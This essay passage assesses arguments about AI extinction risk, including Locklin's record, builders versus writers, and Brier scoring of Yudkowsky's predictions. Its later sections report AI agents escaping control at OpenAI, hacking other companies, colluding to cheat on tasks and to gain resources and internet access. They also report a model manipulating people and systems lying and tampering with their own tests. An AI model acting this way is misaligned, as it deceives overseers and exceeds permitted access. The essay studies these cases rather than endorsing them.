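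The claim that machines can surpass us has also been tested. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls a debate in 2022, when language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that bigger models would manage, and Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, guessed that they wouldn't. The next model could do it, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. The letter doesn't discuss religion, but it shows that sceptics have also made wrong predictions.

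The remaining steps concern training and the first failure. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between training and evolution. They argue that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas engineers adjust every connection in the network, which is more like bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter replied that engineers don't choose those adjustments one by one, but write a scoring rule simple enough to fit in a strand of DNA and let it run. Others objected to the word "alien", arguing that an AI with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous enough if it were far more powerful than everyone else.

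On the first failure, the essay argues that AI will pass through a long middle stage, in which it is as hard to switch off as Microsoft but no more able to conquer the world. People could find and fix its faults then, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Its critics answer that some faults, such as skilful deception, may appear only in very capable systems, and that nobody will recognise the point of no return until after passing it. It is fair to argue from logic where no experiment is possible, and such an argument can justify a lot of caution, but not the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

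## The charge that AI-risk writers have built nothing

Yudkowsky has written about advanced AI for more than two decades, but he isn't known for building any. Critics often conclude that he doesn't understand the technology well enough to predict its future. Locklin made a similar complaint about Drexler, a theorist who had built no device. Locklin hasn't made the charge against Yudkowsky or other writers on AI risk in any traceable post, though it would fit his habit of judging people by their results.

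The charge depends on the unstated premise that people who build a technology foresee its limits better than people who only write about it. This is plausible for the near future. Someone who has spent months getting a model to work knows which data break it and what it costs to run. But knowing where a technology fails today is different from knowing which failures engineers will fix within ten years, or even one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

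The premise also matters only to readers who have to rely on someone else's judgement. Anyone can assess the reasoning about why most goals reward gaining power without knowing who wrote it. But nobody can calculate how often training will instil the wrong goals, so most readers rely partly on an expert, and it is fair to ask what that expert has done. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, calls such reliance reasonable for people new to the subject. Its author later wanted either to drop the post's verdict on how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or to defend it more explicitly.

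### Locklin's record

Locklin is a practitioner himself, so his own predictions test the premise. In early 2020 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an article on the poor economics of AI companies. Locklin responded with a post called "Andreessen-Horowitz craps on 'AI' startups from a great height".

His title exaggerates. a16z's *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different from Traditional Software)* calls the firm "huge believers in the power of AI to transform business" and says it will keep investing. The firm's concern was gross margin, the share of revenue left after a company pays the direct costs of delivering its product. a16z's *AI = Software + Services* (2020) puts this, on anecdotal evidence, at 50 to 60 per cent for AI companies, compared with 60 to 80 per cent or more for ordinary software and 30 to 50 per cent for services such as consulting. AI companies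 had to pay for much more computing.

*AI* (Grace 2020), a short notice of Locklin's post, quotes a passage that appears to be his. According to the passage, a model always needs some human involvement, even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data. A model is generally "man amplified", meaning it makes a skilled person more productive without replacing them. A company that must pay someone half a million dollars a year to keep its neural network producing sensible results should reconsider. If the network makes only a few hundred decisions a year, it may be cheaper to give people a better user interface and let them decide.

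| Date | Locklin's claim | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Drexler's work has contributed nothing useful to science or engineering | Largely right so far |
| January 2019 | Quantum computing is bullshit as a field | Undecided |
| February 2020 | AI startups have heavy costs that ordinary software companies avoid | Right |
| February 2020 | However good the data, a model always needs some human help | Undecided |
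| February 2020 | For a few hundred decisions a year, people may be cheaper than a model | Reasonable then, often out of date now |

None of these claims has a deadline, which makes it hard to prove Locklin wrong.

The claim about costs has held up well. Years later, a16z's *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche* was still defending AI companies with low margins, arguing that low margins at one moment don't show that a business will fail. The firm invests in such companies and would be expected to defend them, but it didn't deny that the margins were low.

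The advice about a few hundred decisions has aged faster. In 2020 a company often had to train a separate model for each task and pay a specialist to maintain it. Determined AI's *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI* predicted that AI companies would need less of this labour once the industry had better infrastructure. Determined AI sold such infrastructure, but its prediction was good. A customer can now ask a general model a question without hiring anyone. Locklin's advice was for companies that needed an expensive specialist, and far fewer companies now do.

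Aaronson, who studies the theory of quantum computers, disagrees with Locklin about them. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he gives his clearest public warning that the world urgently needs to move to codes that a quantum computer could not break. Yet he has also criticised quantum computing companies, so sharply that one investor vowed to pursue him until his university fired him. Locklin condemns the whole field, which leaves no room for distrusting the companies while taking the machines seriously, as Aaronson does.

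The same distinction matters for AI. a16z's *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* says that AI had long produced "mind-bending results" but that it was difficult to build good businesses on them. A company that charges $100 for an answer and spends $60 on computing has a gross margin of 40 per cent, whether the answer is a film recommendation or the proof of a famous theorem. So even if Locklin is right about the startups' costs, that doesn't show how capable AI will become.

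### What AI did in 2026

AI has become very capable. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander says that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth.

On LessWrong, *anaguma's Shortform* relays an account of the events behind the proof by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with AI models as assistants and had published computer-checked proofs of related results, which fits what Locklin meant by "man amplified". OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster that one of the company's internal models had proved that a flow can break down in a finite time, even under a smooth outside force. He worried that OpenAI might have trained the model on drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, the company's programming tool. Locklin's claim that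 a model never stops needing people looks much weaker unless that happened, in which case the two mathematicians contributed to the proof without knowing it.

Other abilities improved too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state. Results like these are strong evidence against a low ceiling on what AI can do, and they are hard to reconcile with Locklin's view that the age of life-changing inventions is mostly over. They support the first step of the doom argument, that machines can surpass us. They don't establish the other four steps, because a machine that can prove theorems and break into computers might still do exactly as its owners wish.

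Evidence of how AI systems have behaved is more relevant to those steps. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and by July some were hacking other companies. Groups of them cooperated to cheat on their tasks and to get resources and internet access. In a similar case, an Anthropic model manipulated people. The three writers have an obvious interest in making this story sound as alarming as possible. Even so, the incidents support the claim that training does not reliably instil the goals designers want, and they didn't require a superintelligence.

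In his remark about human help, Locklin treated supervision as a cost that would make many AI products a bad buy. The agents could do a great deal without close supervision, but nobody wanted what they did. He may have been right that models need people to keep them sensible, but companies let them run anyway.

These groups of agents were repeatedly wiped out, so the incidents don't show that people can't stop such systems. But they show how late outsiders may hear about a problem. OpenAI gave a partial account only at the end of July, and it emerged in August that things had been much worse than the company's first announcements implied. In May 2023 Hinton compared an AI takeover to a nuclear war that everyone loses, but Fortune (2023) reported that he saw one big difference, which is that companies and countries can develop AI in secret far more easily than nuclear weapons.

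### Builders on both sides

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the neural network research that led to today's AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun dismisses the idea. Their disagreement suggests that building a technology is not enough to show people its limits.

Bensinger and colleagues, who write for MIRI, point out that Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, were the three most cited living AI scientists. All three signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a good answer to the claim that only amateurs worry. But the signatories agreed only that the risk deserves attention, which is much less than Yudkowsky believes. Hinton once suggested a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within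 20 years, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. The two figures don't contradict each other, because only the first has a time limit, but it would be unwise to treat either as a measurement.

Besides LeCun, the builders on the other side include Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, who report that critics say their work will destroy the world.

Practitioners have also made bad mistakes about their own technology. In 2016, as Marcus recalls in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would "obviously" do better than them within five years, but it didn't. In 2023 LeCun signed an a16z letter to President Biden that said recent advances had solved the problem that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Martin Casado, one of the two a16z writers on AI companies'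 margins, later admitted this was false. So did another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, who said he hadn't proofread the letter.

One explanation is that builders generalise from the problems they have solved. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* says that people in the field believe a new problem needs only new training examples, so they pay too little attention to how problems differ. Recognising a face, judging an essay and predicting a person's future are different kinds of task. This would explain why builders promise too much, but not why some have expected too little.

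Practical experience does sometimes help. In 2019 Elon Musk was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road the following year, and people took him to mean a million of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that there would be zero by 31 December 2020. To count, a robotaxi had to take a paying member of the public to a destination they chose, on ordinary streets with human drivers, without a human safety driver. The number was zero, and in a later post Brooks believed that it was "still solidly zero". But in 2022 he took three rides in one evening in a driverless taxi run by another company, Cruise. His forecast was right because it was narrow. If he had called driverless taxis obvious nonsense, he would have been wrong within a few years. Musk's company builds cars, so building things doesn't explain why Brooks did better.

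Highly qualified people such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger, so their qualifications can't settle the question.

### Scoring Yudkowsky

This doesn't excuse Yudkowsky from being checked. Predictions can be scored whoever makes them. A common method is the Brier score, which for a single prediction is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 95 per cent to an event that never happens scores about 0.90, while someone who said 50 per cent scores 0.25. The method punishes confident mistakes heavily, so it is a fair test of a man who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone.

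Much of what Yudkowsky wrote is too vague to score this way, but a rough tally is possible. He was wrong to expect nanotechnology by 2010, but he did better on AI. In a post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written before the book came out, Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he and most of his computer science colleagues found Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature". Since then AI systems have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and tampered with the tests used to grade them, and companies have raced one another and dropped their safety promises. Aaronson says Yudkowsky warned of all this. Yudkowsky deserves less credit for predicting that machines would game their tests, because researchers had already seen this happen, but he predicted the general direction better than most of the professionals.

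Aaronson is still far less confident of doom than Yudkowsky. He doubts that an AI's goals will be independent of its abilities in the way that matters, and suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow down any self-copying machines. Being right about early warning signs is evidence that Yudkowsky understands something about AI, but much weaker evidence that he is right about doom. Yudkowsky could help by making predictions as Brooks does, giving a date before which something won't happen, a date by which it will, or both.

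Yudkowsky might also have built nothing in the sense that his early start may not have produced a way to make AI safe. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that nobody achieved anything significant with the ten-year head start, because most useful safety research needs an actual AI to work on. Yudkowsky conceded much of this when he announced that the technical work wouldn't finish in time. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* also accuses the community of hostility to people who do build. It says that 100,000 people die every day of preventable causes, and that advanced AI applied to medicine and molecular manufacturing could save many of them. If so, delay would do serious harm, but only if the AI is safe, which the two sides dispute.

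Aaronson used to ask Yudkowsky's followers what they wanted him to do, supposing they were right, and he still thinks that was a good question in 2008. He now sees clear answers, such as safety regulation and more research. He also says one can argue that Yudkowsky sped up the thing he feared by drawing the attention of people such as Musk and Google's founders to advanced AI. Aaronson says that attention played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then of OpenAI.
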